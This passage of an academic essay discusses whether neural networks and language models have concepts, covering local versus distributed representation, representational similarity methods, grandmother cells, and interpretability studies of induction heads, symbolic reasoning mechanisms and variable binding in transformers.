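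Machery also argues that if each concept gives access to only a narrow body of information, people will miss relevant facts elsewhere, but if it gives access to a very wide one, it hardly works as a label. A chain of concepts might help, since "toast" can lead to "margarine" and "margarine" to "palm oil" without any of them giving access to everything. But this only partly solves the problem, because something still has to keep the chain from leading to irrelevant concepts.

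### Do language models have concepts?

Fisher, in *Distinctively Human*, uses Shea's account to argue that large language models lack concepts. A person who wonders whether to plant lavender by the front door can imagine its scent and the sound of bees. According to Fisher, language models can't do this because they have no senses and can't move, so they have no means of simulating seeing, smelling or picking lavender. She adds that they don't seem to have a long-term memory for facts and instead generate likely sequences of words that happen to express facts. She leaves open whether they can reason abstractly.

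The premise about the senses is no longer true as a general claim. The leading models of 2026 process images as well as text, some process sound, and developers have connected some models to robots. None of the leading chatbots smells lavender or has a body of its own, so the premise still holds for much of what Fisher describes. Processing a picture doesn't show that a model can simulate one. To meet Shea's condition, the word "lavender" would have to activate the model's visual representations when there is no picture, and the model would have to use them to reach a conclusion.

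The premise about memory is true only in a narrow sense. In ordinary use, a model doesn't change its weights to store a new fact, but many products let it save notes and consult them in later conversations. Patching, as in the example of "Berlin" and "Paris", can also identify internal states that carry a fact from training and that the model uses, so the model does more than produce words that happen to be true. Fisher may still be right that this use of facts isn't much like human recall.

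Her argument also depends on which special-purpose systems a concept needs. Shea includes systems that aren't tied to any sense, such as spaces that arrange things by abstract similarities. Grand and colleagues compared people with a model that had learnt its arrangement of animals from text alone. If spaces like this are enough, a model without senses could have concepts, though less rich than ours. Current models have at most part of what they need if concepts require perception, movement and feeling.

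## Whether single units need fixed meanings

In the similarity space of tigers and dolphins, a whole position represents each animal, and no single coordinate has to stand for anything. A critic might doubt that a position can do the work of a representation, and could argue as follows:

1. Explanations of thought and behaviour cite states with content as causes.
2. Such an explanation works only if the same state can occur again and we can identify it when it does.
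3. In a neural network, single units are the only things we can identify again in this way.
4. So single units need fixed meanings.

The steps come from separate debates about beliefs, about whether two minds can share a meaning, and about neurons. All rely on the distinction between local and distributed representation.

### Local and distributed representation

A local representation gives each thing its own unit, while a distributed one represents each thing as a pattern across many units, each of which takes part in the patterns for many things. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, point out that a representation is local or distributed only relative to a set of things. Their example is the interactive activation model, a 1981 network that reads four-letter words and has a unit for each letter in each position and a unit for each word. The word "time"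 activates the units for "t" in the first position, "i" in the second, and so on. The letter layer is local for letters but distributed for words, since the unit for "t" in the first position also responds to "tape".

A unit's activity doesn't always reveal which kind of representation it belongs to, because a unit can respond to several inputs and still represent only one. In the same model, for example, "blur" strongly activates its own word unit but also partly activates the unit for "blue".

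### Beliefs as causes

The first step requires beliefs to be separate states that can act, or fail to act, one at a time, as Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) illustrate in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and common sense assumes that there is a fact about which one did, even though he holds both.

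Ramsey and colleagues argue that some networks have no separate state for each proposition they store. They trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to classify 16 sentences as true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It also correctly classified "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set. They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many weights, and no particular difference stored the added sentence.

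Some of these differences may mean little, because networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights usually end up with different weights. But the main point doesn't depend on comparing the networks. Within either network, each weight affects the answers to many sentences, so according to Ramsey and colleagues, it makes no sense to ask whether the information that dogs have fur played a part in a particular answer.

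One reply is that the belief is the activation pattern. "Dogs have fur" produced the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12) in the four hidden units, and each sentence had its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues object that people keep their beliefs for years, while a pattern lasts only as long as the network is processing the sentence. The disposition to produce the pattern does last, but they argue that these dispositions can't act one at a time because the same weights underlie all of them.

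Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offer a counterexample to the claim that if the units and connections behind one representation are active, every other representation they encode must be active too. The claim could fail if a hidden unit has an activity of 0 for some input, because its outgoing weights then contribute nothing to the network's answer, whatever else they help to store.

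Ramsey and colleagues concede that a hidden system of separate encodings would seriously undermine their argument, and they leave it to critics to find one. Patching has since made their question easier to test. If patching in a component saved from the France run changes "Berlin" to "Paris", then the answer depends on what that component carried. This suggests that we can ask which information played a part, even in a large network, although it isn't the same as finding a separately stored belief.

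Ramsey and colleagues conclude only that if human memory works like their networks, then people don't have beliefs as common sense conceives them. Egan replies in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that a theory's failure to vindicate common sense doesn't show that common sense is false, just as quantum physics doesn't show that there are no tables.

Giving units fixed meanings wouldn't necessarily produce separate beliefs either. If one unit stood for dogs and another for fur, the connection between them might store the belief that dogs have fur. But if a hidden unit stood for furry animals, its weights would still be used for sentences about dogs, cats and bears. Ramsey and colleagues' argument is mainly about how networks store information. It leaves open what the temporary activation patterns represent, and Shea's distinction between content-specific and content-general steps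 depends only on those patterns.

### The same content in different contexts

The second step requires a state to be the same from one occasion to the next. Smolensky doubted that a constituent means exactly the same thing in every context, which challenges this requirement. In his coffee example, a network's units stand for small features. The network's pattern for a cup with coffee includes an upright container, a porcelain surface, a handle, a hot liquid, a burnt smell, and a brown liquid touching porcelain. Removing the features of an empty cup leaves a hot brown liquid that smells burnt and touches porcelain.

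That remainder represents coffee as it is in a cup. If we start with the representation of a can of coffee and subtract the can, the remainder represents dry granules, and if we start with a coffee tree and subtract the tree, it represents beans. Smolensky concluded that "coffee" is represented by a family of patterns that resemble each other to varying degrees, not by one pattern that is the same in every context.

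In the coffee example, each unit has a fixed meaning, such as "burnt smell", but the set of units that represents coffee varies. The example therefore challenges the idea that a content always has the same vehicle, though it can be misread as evidence against fixed meanings for units. An explanation can tolerate some of this variation as long as the different patterns have enough in common to produce similar effects.

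### The same content in different networks

It is harder to say when two networks are in the same state, especially if they have different numbers of units. Paul Churchland proposed that two concepts are similar if they have similar positions in an activation space, a view known as state-space semantics. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this explains similarity of meaning only if both concepts are in the same space. Two spaces are the same only if their dimensions mean the same thing, so the theory assumes the sameness of meaning it was supposed to explain.

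If each unit is a dimension with its own meaning, networks with different numbers of units could never represent the same content. *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (Shea, 2003) gives Fodor and Lepore's example of a space with dimensions for "wet" and "potable", which can't represent the same thing as a space that has a third dimension for "H₂O".

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered this objection with a method that does not depend on what the dimensions mean. They presented the same stimuli to both networks, measured the distance between every pair of hidden patterns in each network, and calculated how strongly the two sets of distances correlated.

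For example, suppose a network with two hidden units represents red as (0, 0), yellow as (0.3, 0) and blue as (0, 0.6). Another network, with three hidden units, represents them as (0.4, 0.4, 0.5), (0.5, 0.6, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.6, 0.1). No unit in the second network behaves like a unit in the first. But in both networks, red is 0.3 from yellow and 0.6 from blue, and yellow is about 0.67 from blue, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1, the highest possible.

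### Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks

Laakso and Cottrell tried their method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample came with 12 measurements of how much light it reflected at different wavelengths. They encoded the samples in four ways, as if for four species with different senses:

- The "real" encoding gave the network the 12 measurements as numbers between 0 and 1.
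- The "binary" encoding wrote each measurement as eight binary digits, which made 96 inputs.
- The "gaussian" encoding spread each measurement over five units, with the most activity in the units closest to its value.
- The "sequential" encoding left out the measurements and gave the network only the three digits of the sample's number, from 001 to 627.

The sequential encoding still carried some information about colour, because the samples were in colour order, starting with 115 reds and 120 yellows.

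For each encoding, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks with three hidden units and different random starting weights. They used 523 samples for training and held back 104 to decide when to stop. They then compared the distances between the hidden patterns for all 196,251 pairs of samples.

Networks with the same encoding developed similar arrangements, with correlations above 0.87. Correlations across the real, binary and Gaussian encodings were still above 0.8. The sequential networks matched the others somewhat less well.

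We can only judge these numbers against how similar the inputs were before training. The real and gaussian inputs already had a correlation of nearly 1, so we would expect those networks to agree. The binary inputs had a correlation of only about 0.6 with each of those two, so training brought these networks closer together. The sequential inputs are the most informative case, because their hidden patterns were correlated with those of the other networks even though the inputs themselves were almost uncorrelated with the rest.

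Some of this agreement comes from the task, because all the networks learnt to give the same five labels and training tends to move samples with the same label closer together. The agreement is still enough to answer Fodor and Lepore's objection that such networks could not be compared at all. In a later study, which Shea describes, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, ranked the distances from shortest to longest, and compared the rankings. The arrangements were similar except in networks with fewer than three hidden units.

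Fodor and Lepore also argued that similarity of content makes no sense without identity of content. Shea agrees but thinks the method allows for identity, as the limiting case of a perfect match. Two networks with the same design, starting weights and training would match perfectly, though this hardly ever happens in practice.

But matching distances alone can't show that two networks represent the same things. A network trained on five smells might happen to arrange them in the same way that another arranges five colours. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this problem because they know which stimulus produced each pattern. Churchland's later version of his theory deals with it by requiring points with content to have causal relations to features of the world as well as to each other.

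*Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) introduced a related method, which neuroscientists now use, for comparing brain recordings with computer models whose units don't correspond to neurons one to one. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that such comparisons can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism. For the second step, the method shows that we can compare whole arrangements without matching units. It doesn't show that two networks use their patterns in the same way.

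### Grandmother cells

Neuroscientists have long used the term "grandmother cell", often mockingly, for a neuron that represents one particular person or thing. Quiroga and colleagues renewed interest in the idea in 2005, when they reported neurons in the human temporal lobe that seemed to respond specifically to Jennifer Aniston or Halle Berry. Bowers (2009), in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells*, argued that such findings are evidence for local representation and against distributed representation.

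Plaut and McClelland reply that nobody can establish that a neuron responds to only one thing without testing it on everything. In one study that Bowers cites, one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. It might have responded to many more faces if the experimenters had shown them.

Researchers can still estimate how selective such neurons are. Quiroga and colleagues estimated that each familiar thing activates about two in every 1,000 neurons in the medial temporal lobe, or about two million of the roughly one billion neurons there. They concluded that each neuron may respond to between 50 and 150 things.

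Bowers suggested that those 50 to 150 things might all be pictures of the same person. Plaut and McClelland reply that a person could then recognise far too few things. The lowest estimate was that a neuron responds to 0.2 per cent of all distinct stimuli, and if that 0.2 per cent were a single thing, a person could recognise only 500 things.

They also question what the "one thing" would be, using the example of a piece of toast that Bowers ate one morning. He had never seen that piece before, so he can't have had a unit for it. If he had a unit for toast in general, it would respond to both buttered and unbuttered toast, and that difference sometimes matters. Adding a unit for each kind of toast leaves the same problem for finer differences. And if every piece he has ever eaten has its own unit, he must recognise a new one by using many of these units together, which is no longer a local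 representation.

In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers argues that the theory only ever concerned familiar items, and that nobody proposed neurons for novel faces or thoughts. On this account, the theory doesn't require a unit for each individual piece of toast, but it leaves open which familiar kinds of toast have one.

The third step is that single units are the *only* things we can identify again. Bowers's evidence could not establish this even if he is right about the neurons, because the recordings show at most that some neurons are highly selective. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* accepts that such neurons exist but questions whether this matters.

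Plaut and McClelland think that how selective units are depends on the task. When similar inputs need similar outputs, networks tend to use many active units, which helps them generalise. When similar inputs need different outputs, as with faces or the meanings of words, networks tend to use fewer active units, which reduces interference. On this view, highly selective units are one of several solutions that training can find.

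### Clusters as vehicles

In his thesis and in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007), Shea proposes that the vehicles of content are clusters of nearby activation patterns rather than single units. Suppose a layer has two units, and after training, pictures of trains produce patterns near (0.2, 0.8), cherries near (0.8, 0.2), dogs near (0.8, 0.8) and cups near (0.2, 0.2). The first unit is highly active for cherries and dogs, and the second for trains and dogs. Neither combination is a natural category, so it would be odd to give either unit its own meaning. But the four clusters are easy to tell apart, and we can identify each one again when a new picture produces a pattern inside it.

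Shea compares this with a digital computer. In his example, the machine treats any voltage up to 1.4 volts as a 0 and any higher voltage as a 1, so we can describe what it computes without mentioning exact voltages. He admits the comparison is imperfect, because a pattern's position within a cluster may affect what the network does next.

On Shea's account, a cluster represents the property that its training samples share, if that property distinguishes them from the samples in other clusters and is relevant to the task. A hidden layer can therefore represent things that nobody labelled. NETtalk, a 1987 network that learnt to pronounce English text, had to produce individual speech sounds, but the patterns in its hidden layer also separated vowels from consonants. Clusters can also misrepresent an input, as when a cherry tomato produces a pattern in the cherry cluster and the network represents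 it as a cherry.

Shea's main reason for giving clusters content is that many networks respond correctly to new samples, which they can't do by repeating memorised responses. We can explain a correct response if the new sample falls into an existing cluster because it shares a relevant property with the training samples. This also supports the first step of the critic's argument, that explanations cite content. Shea gives the example of a network that was supposed to find tanks in photographs but failed on a new batch, though the researchers apparently never published the story. The original photographs with tanks were taken in the morning and those without in the afternoon, so the network had learnt to track the light.

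Clusters also help with Fodor and Lepore's objection, because networks with different numbers of units can sort the same samples into the same clusters. Shea uses the distances between patterns to find the clusters, but he doesn't make these distances part of what the clusters mean. Two networks could therefore share all their contents even if Laakso and Cottrell's method gave them a low similarity score.

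His account has limits. It takes the meaning of the outputs from whoever trained the network, and it needs a way to rule out artificial properties, such as "red or blue or green or yellow", which every red sample also has. It also fits sharp categories better than quantities that vary smoothly, such as brightness. Researchers who study current models often look for directions in activation space instead of clusters. But we can identify directions again, as we can clusters, so the third step is false and the critic's argument fails. Single units can have fixed meanings, but a network can represent things even if its units don't have them.

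### Vehicles and transitions

None of this settles whether a network's steps are content-specific. Suppose a layer has one unit for fur and one for metal, so that fur produces the pattern (1, 0) and metal produces (0, 1). A dog-head unit in the next layer has a weight of 1 from the fur unit and 0 from the metal unit, so its input is 1 for fur and 0 for metal. Now suppose an engineer rotates the patterns to (0.6, 0.8) for fur and (−0.8, 0.6) for metal, and changes the dog-head unit's weights to 0.6 and 0.8. Its input is still 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1 for fur and −0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0 for metal.

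The representation of fur was local and is now distributed, but the step from fur to dog head is still right because of the same facts about dogs. Shea notes that Smolensky showed the reverse change, from distributed to local representations, is always possible in networks with linear activation functions.

Real systems fill all four combinations of vehicle and transition:

| | Content-specific steps | Content-general steps |
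|---|---|---|
| Units that each have one meaning | The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 | Finding matching roles in LISA |
| Distributed patterns | Turning letters into speech sounds in NETtalk | Comparing stored patterns in the differentiable neural computer |

The dog-head circuit is the best-known case of units that appear to have a single meaning and were learned in training. Olah and colleagues traced it in *Zoom In* (2020), largely by generating images that strongly excite each unit and examining the weights between units. Some units respond to dog heads facing left, and others to dog heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other for several layers and then both excite units that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. These steps are likely to be right only because of what dogs look like, so they are content-specific.

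The word "apparently" is necessary because other units in InceptionV1 respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one that responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Units like this may result from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. The interactive activation model is a clearer example of units with fixed meanings doing content-specific computation. Its designers gave each word a unit, and the step from the four letters to "time" is right only because English spells the word that way.

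LISA, the model that uses timing to show who has which role, has single units for particular people and roles as well as its shared pool of property units. When it compares two situations, it strengthens connections between units that are active at the same time to find which person in one corresponds to which in the other. This procedure is the same for lovers as for teachers or thieves, so it belongs near the content-general end of the scale, although LISA's designers assigned its units instead of letting training find them.

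In the bottom row, NETtalk's hidden patterns are distributed, but its steps are specific to English pronunciation. The differentiable neural computer uses the same calculation to compare its current key with every stored pattern. This calculation is content-general as long as its output represents only how similar two patterns are.

The two questions are still connected in practice, because researchers have to find the vehicles before they can test the steps. In the rotated layer, the second unit has an activity of 0.8 for fur and 0.6 for metal. A researcher who took single units as the vehicles might label it "fur or metal" and conclude that the step to "dog head" is unreliable. If they looked at whole patterns instead, they would find a reliable step from fur to dog head, and could then ask whether it depends on the subject matter.

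## Evidence of content-general operations inside transformers

Shea and Millière disagree about how far language models have learnt steps that don't depend on the subject matter. In his 2024 book, Shea suspects that these models may not reason in broadly-logical ways internally, even when their answers look logical. Millière holds that they learn a broad repertoire of content-general operations, though he thinks these are general only to a degree. In his reply to commentators, Shea adds that research into the inner workings of trained networks is "in its infancy".

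### AND and OR in small networks

Shea cites *AND does not mean OR*, in which Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick (2021) trained small language models on 100,000 sentences of propositional logic. The artificial language had five interchangeable symbols each for "and", "or" and "not". If a model had learnt what these symbols mean, its vectors for the five "and" symbols should resemble each other more than they resemble the vectors for "or". The models did separate "not" from the rest, but grammar alone makes that possible, since "not" applies to one sentence while "and" and "or" join two. They mostly failed to separate "and" from "or". Only one model separated them completely, a small transformer whose training sentences came with the truth value of every variable.

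This is weak evidence about current language models. The networks had at most 545,000 weights, and their training text contained few clues to how "and" and "or" differ. In one corpus, the two words could appear in exactly the same places. In another, Traylor and colleagues left out contradictions, so "x or not x" could appear but "x and not x" never did. But contradictions were probably already rare in the unfiltered text, because models trained on it produced them less than 3 per cent of the time.

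Traylor and colleagues call their results suggestive. They also examined only the vector each symbol has before the network takes its context into account. Later layers might treat "and" and "or" differently even if the two start out with similar vectors.

### How an induction head works

Millière's main example of a content-general operation is the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the same text. Suppose a text reads "zorp quin blat zorp". If the pattern repeats, the next word will be "quin". To see how a transformer can get there, let the vectors for "zorp", "quin" and "blat" be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The operation takes two heads in different layers:

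1. The first head copies each word's vector to the next position. The position of "quin" now holds its own vector, (0, 1, 0), and separately the vector of the word before it, (1, 0, 0).
2. The second head, which is the induction head proper, takes the current word's vector as its query and the previous-word vectors as its keys. The current word is the second "zorp", so the dot product is 1 at "quin" and 0 at the other three positions.
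3. If scaling multiplies these scores by 5, softmax gives "quin" a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3), or about 0.98.
4. The values are the words' own vectors, so the output is close to (0, 1, 0) and the model predicts "quin".

None of the weights in this example are specific to "zorp". The query matches the key because they are the same vector, as they would be for any word. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that the induction rule works for any two words, unlike a fixed table of which word usually follows which.

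The head compares vectors, however, so it would treat another word with the vector (0.9, 0, 0.4) almost as if it were "zorp". Olsson and colleagues suspected that large models use such near matches, for example to translate word by word after finding a word with the same meaning in the other language.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. Early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, induction heads formed and the models abruptly became better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. They had strong causal evidence that induction heads were responsible for most of this ability in small models with only attention layers. For large models, the evidence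 was mainly correlational, and later researchers have argued that other heads matter more. This dispute doesn't affect whether an induction head's operation is content-general.

### Patterns over arbitrary words

An induction head needs something in the text to repeat. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task in which only the pattern repeats and the words are new each time. They gave Llama3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, prompts like this one:

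- lamp fork lamp
- rope mint rope
- desk goat …

The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "desk". The model was right 95 per cent of the time on this task and an equivalent ABB task, with randomly chosen English tokens.

Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of attention heads do this in sequence. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the third word of each example with the first two and mark it as an A or a B, depending on which one it matches. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the marked examples to predict that an A comes next. In later layers, "retrieval heads" copy the word that fills the A role in the unfinished line.

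To separate a word from its role, the researchers used a second prompt with the lines "fork lamp lamp", "mint rope rope" and "goat desk". This prompt follows the pattern ABB, but its third words, including the correct answer "desk", are the same as in the first prompt. They then patched the outputs of heads from the second prompt into the first. If a head carried only a word, the model should still answer "desk". If it carried the role B, the answer should shift towards "goat", the B in the first prompt's unfinished line.

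A small set of heads produced this shift. Those in early layers acted at the third word of each example, and those in middle layers acted at the end of the prompt, as the proposal predicts. Patching with another pair of prompts, which had the same pattern but the two words of the last line swapped, located the retrieval heads. Ablation results were consistent with the patching results. Removing the heads with the strongest effects quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas removing the weakest heads in the same layers did so only once almost all of them were gone.

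The symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce "function vectors" (the scores for the two roles had a correlation of 0.82). A function vector represents the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. For instance, a function vector from a prompt about opposites can make a model give the opposite of a word in a new prompt. Most of the symbolic induction heads were not ordinary induction heads (the correlation was 0.13).

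This is much better evidence than the study of "and" and "or", because it tests steps in a large model by intervening on them. But the main patching analysis used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly. The outputs of the first two groups of heads also varied somewhat with the particular words, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the model probably carries out an approximate version of the procedure. Millière similarly describes variable binding in transformers as "fuzzy", because the subspaces that hold the values don't always behave like separate slots in a computer's memory.

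### Same answers, different computations

Li and Webb (2026) asked in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* when training produces such an operation. They trained networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns, with one example and an unfinished line in each prompt. In some training sets, any word could fill either role. In others, half of the words appeared only as A and half only as B, so a network could take a shortcut. If "lamp" is always an A, a network that sees "lamp" in third place can tell that the pattern is ABA without checking whether it matches the first word.

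Li and Webb tested which method a network used by changing its internal state at the third word. They subtracted the average activation for ABA prompts and added the average for ABB prompts, or the reverse, then counted how often the answer flipped to the one the other pattern requires. The answer flipped in 98 per cent of cases when words could fill either role, but almost never when every word had a fixed role. All of these networks were almost perfect on new prompts that resembled their training, so their accuracy didn't show which method they had learnt.

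The difference appeared when Li and Webb reversed the roles, so that words that had always been A now appeared as B. Networks that had learnt fixed roles for a vocabulary of 100 words failed this test. Networks with a much larger vocabulary passed it even if every word had kept a fixed role in training, perhaps because comparing two words is easier to learn than thousands of separate associations. Networks with small vocabularies could also change their method, and their flip rate rose sharply when Li and Webb kept training them long after they had reached high accuracy.

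The general method didn't require attention either. A plain network with four hidden layers and no attention reached a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five runs, although it took about twice as long as a transformer to learn. This counts against the first premise of Shea's argument for adding explicit memory, that basic networks naturally produce content-specific steps. At least on this task, varied training data mattered more than architecture. The task was small, though, and the transformers reproduced only the first of the three stages in Llama3-70B. They applied the pattern differently, by rotating the subspaces that held the two candidate words.

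### Copying words and copying meanings

One model can contain both a very general copying operation and one that depends more on meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) compare these to two ways of reading a word, sounding out its letters or recognising it whole. Some patients with brain damage can no longer sound out words but can still recognise them, and one such patient read "canary" as "parrot".

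Feucht and colleagues studied four language models with about 7 or 8 billion weights each. Rare words often consist of several tokens, so "waxwing" might be "w", "ax" and "wing". When a model is about to copy the word, its token induction heads attend to "w", the next token. Other heads, which Feucht and colleagues call concept induction heads, attend to the end of the word, where models tend to store information about its meaning. They found the concept induction heads by patching. These heads raised the probability that "ax" would follow "w" before the model had produced "w", which suggests that they carry the whole word.

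They then ablated each group of heads while the models copied or transformed lists of words. In Llama-2-7b, the results were:

| Task | Without token induction heads | Without concept induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Fails | Little effect |
| Translating, or giving synonyms or antonyms | Little effect | Impaired |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |

Two of the other models behaved similarly, while the results for the fourth, Pythia-6.9b, were less clear.

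The concept heads also carried meanings between languages. Feucht and colleagues took these heads' outputs from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish into Italian and patched them into a prompt that translated another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then gave the Chinese word for "child". Patching the outputs of the heads that produce function vectors instead changed the output language but not the meaning.

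Concept induction is content-general, like token induction, because the heads work the same way whichever meaning they carry. The same heads carry the meanings of "child" and "waxwing". The model performs the content-specific steps before and after, when it converts the tokens "w", "ax", "wing" into the meaning of a kind of bird and then converts that meaning into a Chinese word. Concept heads do have a narrower range than token induction heads, because they need something meaningful to carry. For strings of random tokens, the largest effect of any head on the token after next was at most a third as large as for names and other meaningful units.

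### Following chains of assignments

Copying a word is simpler than keeping track of what several names stand for. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million weights to do this for short programs. A shortened example is:

- m = 7
- r = m
- k = 4
- p = k
- t = p
- t?

The answer is 4, because t gets its value from p, p from k, and k is 4. The actual programs each had 16 assignments and a query, and used 26 letters and ten digits. The network had to follow between one and four assignments to find the answer. The programs also contained irrelevant chains, like the one from r to m in the example.

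The network learnt in three phases. At first it learnt only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12 per cent of the time. It then began to favour digits from the first two lines, which raised its accuracy to 56 per cent because longer chains tended to start there. In the example, this shortcut would give 7. Finally, its accuracy rose above 99.9 per cent on programs it hadn't seen. It can't have done this by memorising programs, because it trained on 450,000 of them, and there are more than 10³⁶ possible programs even if we count only those whose sixteen lines each assign a digit to a different letter.

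To trace how the network found the answer, Wu and colleagues ran each program again with a different starting digit, changing "k = 4" to "k = 9", for example. They patched activations from the second run into the first, one position and layer at a time, and checked whether the answer changed to 9. The digit's effect followed the chain, moving from the line "k = 4" to the right-hand side of "p = k", then to the right-hand side of "t = p", and finally to the query. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps of longer chains, which suggests that the network reuses similar machinery instead of learning each step separately.

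The network also represented variable names and values separately. Wu and colleagues identified 10 directions in activation space that carried the digit and 26 that carried the variable's name. Swapping only the directions for the digit had the predicted effect in 92 per cent of cases, and swapping only those for the name did so in 87 per cent. This is good evidence of role-filler independence within this task. The signal grew weaker in long chains, and in programs with four steps Wu and colleagues could not trace it past the second assignment.

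The network kept using its earlier shortcut even after it had learnt to follow chains. When the answer was on the first line, its first layers usually copied that digit straight to the end of the program. It used the general procedure only when the shortcut would have failed. The same network can therefore use a general procedure on some inputs and a shortcut suited to its training data on others.

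### Binding in larger models

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how nine large language models, with 2 to 72 billion weights, recall which things were paired in a text. A typical prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and then asks what Tim loves. Earlier studies had suggested that models find the answer by position, choosing the fourth thing because Tim is in the fourth pair.

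Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed a second prompt that could distinguish this method from two others. In it, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They patched the state at the end of this prompt into the first one. The answer then depends on what the state carries:

- A position would lead to "jam", because Ann was in the second pair of the new prompt and "jam" is in the second pair of the old one.
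- The name "Ann" would lead to "ale", which is what Ann loves in the old prompt.
- A direct pointer to the answer would lead to "pie".

The models used all three methods. In lists of 20 pairs, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers for pairs in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from pairs close to the right position, suggesting that the position signal was imprecise there. The name and the pointer compensated for much of this imprecision. A mathematical model that combined the three methods predicted the language models' next-token probabilities with 95 per cent agreement.

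All three methods seem to work for any person and any food. The first fails because the list is long, not because of the subject matter, so it can be content-general and still unreliable.

### General over what?

A sceptic could say that these operations do have a subject matter, which is text. The first head in the "zorp" example copies information from one position to the next, which is useful only because neighbouring positions hold neighbouring words. If someone shuffled the words first, the network would do the same arithmetic, but its predictions would be worthless. On this view, an induction head is specific to tokens and their order, just as the brain's map of places is specific to locations and distances.

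The test from the 2024 definition gives a mixed result for induction heads. The items can vary freely, but the relation between them must stay the same, as with the portraits in the Romanov family tree. However, order in a sequence is a much broader relation than descent. The same mechanism could continue a repeating pattern in musical notes, moves in a game or daily temperatures. An induction head therefore belongs towards the general end of Shea's scale, though not at the very end.

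Its prediction also has the weakness of all inductive inference. Two lines of the form ABA fit the rule "always ABA", but they also fit "ABA twice, then ABB", a rule that resembles Goodman's "grue". A model that answers "desk" is biased toward the first rule, and that bias is reliable only because texts and puzzles usually follow the simpler rule.

The programs that Wu and colleagues used come closer to deduction. If t is p, p is k and k is 4, then t must be 4, provided that no later line changes them, and the same inference holds for any other names and values. It depends only on the meaning of "=", and many logicians count identity as a logical term. But the experiment used only letters and digits from the network's training set, so it doesn't show how wide a range of symbols the network's own operation can handle.

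### Unusual fillers

These experiments provide little evidence about truly unfamiliar items. The "random" tokens came from a vocabulary the model had been trained on, and a tokenizer would probably split even "zorp" into two or three familiar pieces. Feucht and colleagues drew their tokens from real documents to avoid ones that had hardly occurred in training, since these can behave oddly. That was sensible for finding the heads, but it excluded the cases most likely to show where the operation stops working. A token with a poorly trained vector might not match itself clearly or might match something else.

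Millière and Buckner distinguish interpolation, where a new case is similar to those in training, from extrapolation, where it isn't. A new combination of familiar tokens could count as either, depending on how "similar" is defined. The reversed roles in Li and Webb's experiment are a more demanding test because the pattern conflicts with what the network had learnt about each word. Li and Webb found a similar effect when networks had to bind an entity to an attribute. When any token could be an entity or an attribute, changing the internal link between the two changed the answer in 100 per cent of cases. When each token had only ever had one of these roles and the test reversed it, the figure fell to 44 per cent.

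This suggests that researchers should report errors by type of filler. A model with 95 per cent accuracy on random tokens could be making occasional mistakes with all of them, which would be noise in a general operation. Alternatively, it could be failing nearly always with a few, which would mean that the operation has a limited range.

### Reliance in ordinary text

A model may have a general operation but seldom use it. Most of the experiments use artificial prompts to rule out other ways of getting the answer, but ordinary text usually allows several. In Feucht and colleagues' table, for example, models could still copy English words after losing either group of heads, so we can't tell which route they normally use.

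In a more informative experiment, they asked Llama-2-7b to copy an English sentence after ablating its 32 strongest token induction heads. It produced a paraphrase, with some words missing or in a different order. When they did the same to Llama-3-8b with a piece of code, it wrote equivalent code in another style. So these models seem to rely on token induction in meaningful text, at least to get the exact wording right. For binding, Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that their combined model also holds for much longer inputs, in which open-ended text separates the groups of names and things. These inputs are closer to ordinary text, although the groups still follow a template.

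Wu and colleagues' network could follow any chain in its programs, but it still used a shortcut when the first line held the answer. Language models have had far more opportunity to learn such shortcuts, so finding a general mechanism with artificial prompts doesn't show how often they use it to answer ordinary prompts.

### From copying to logic

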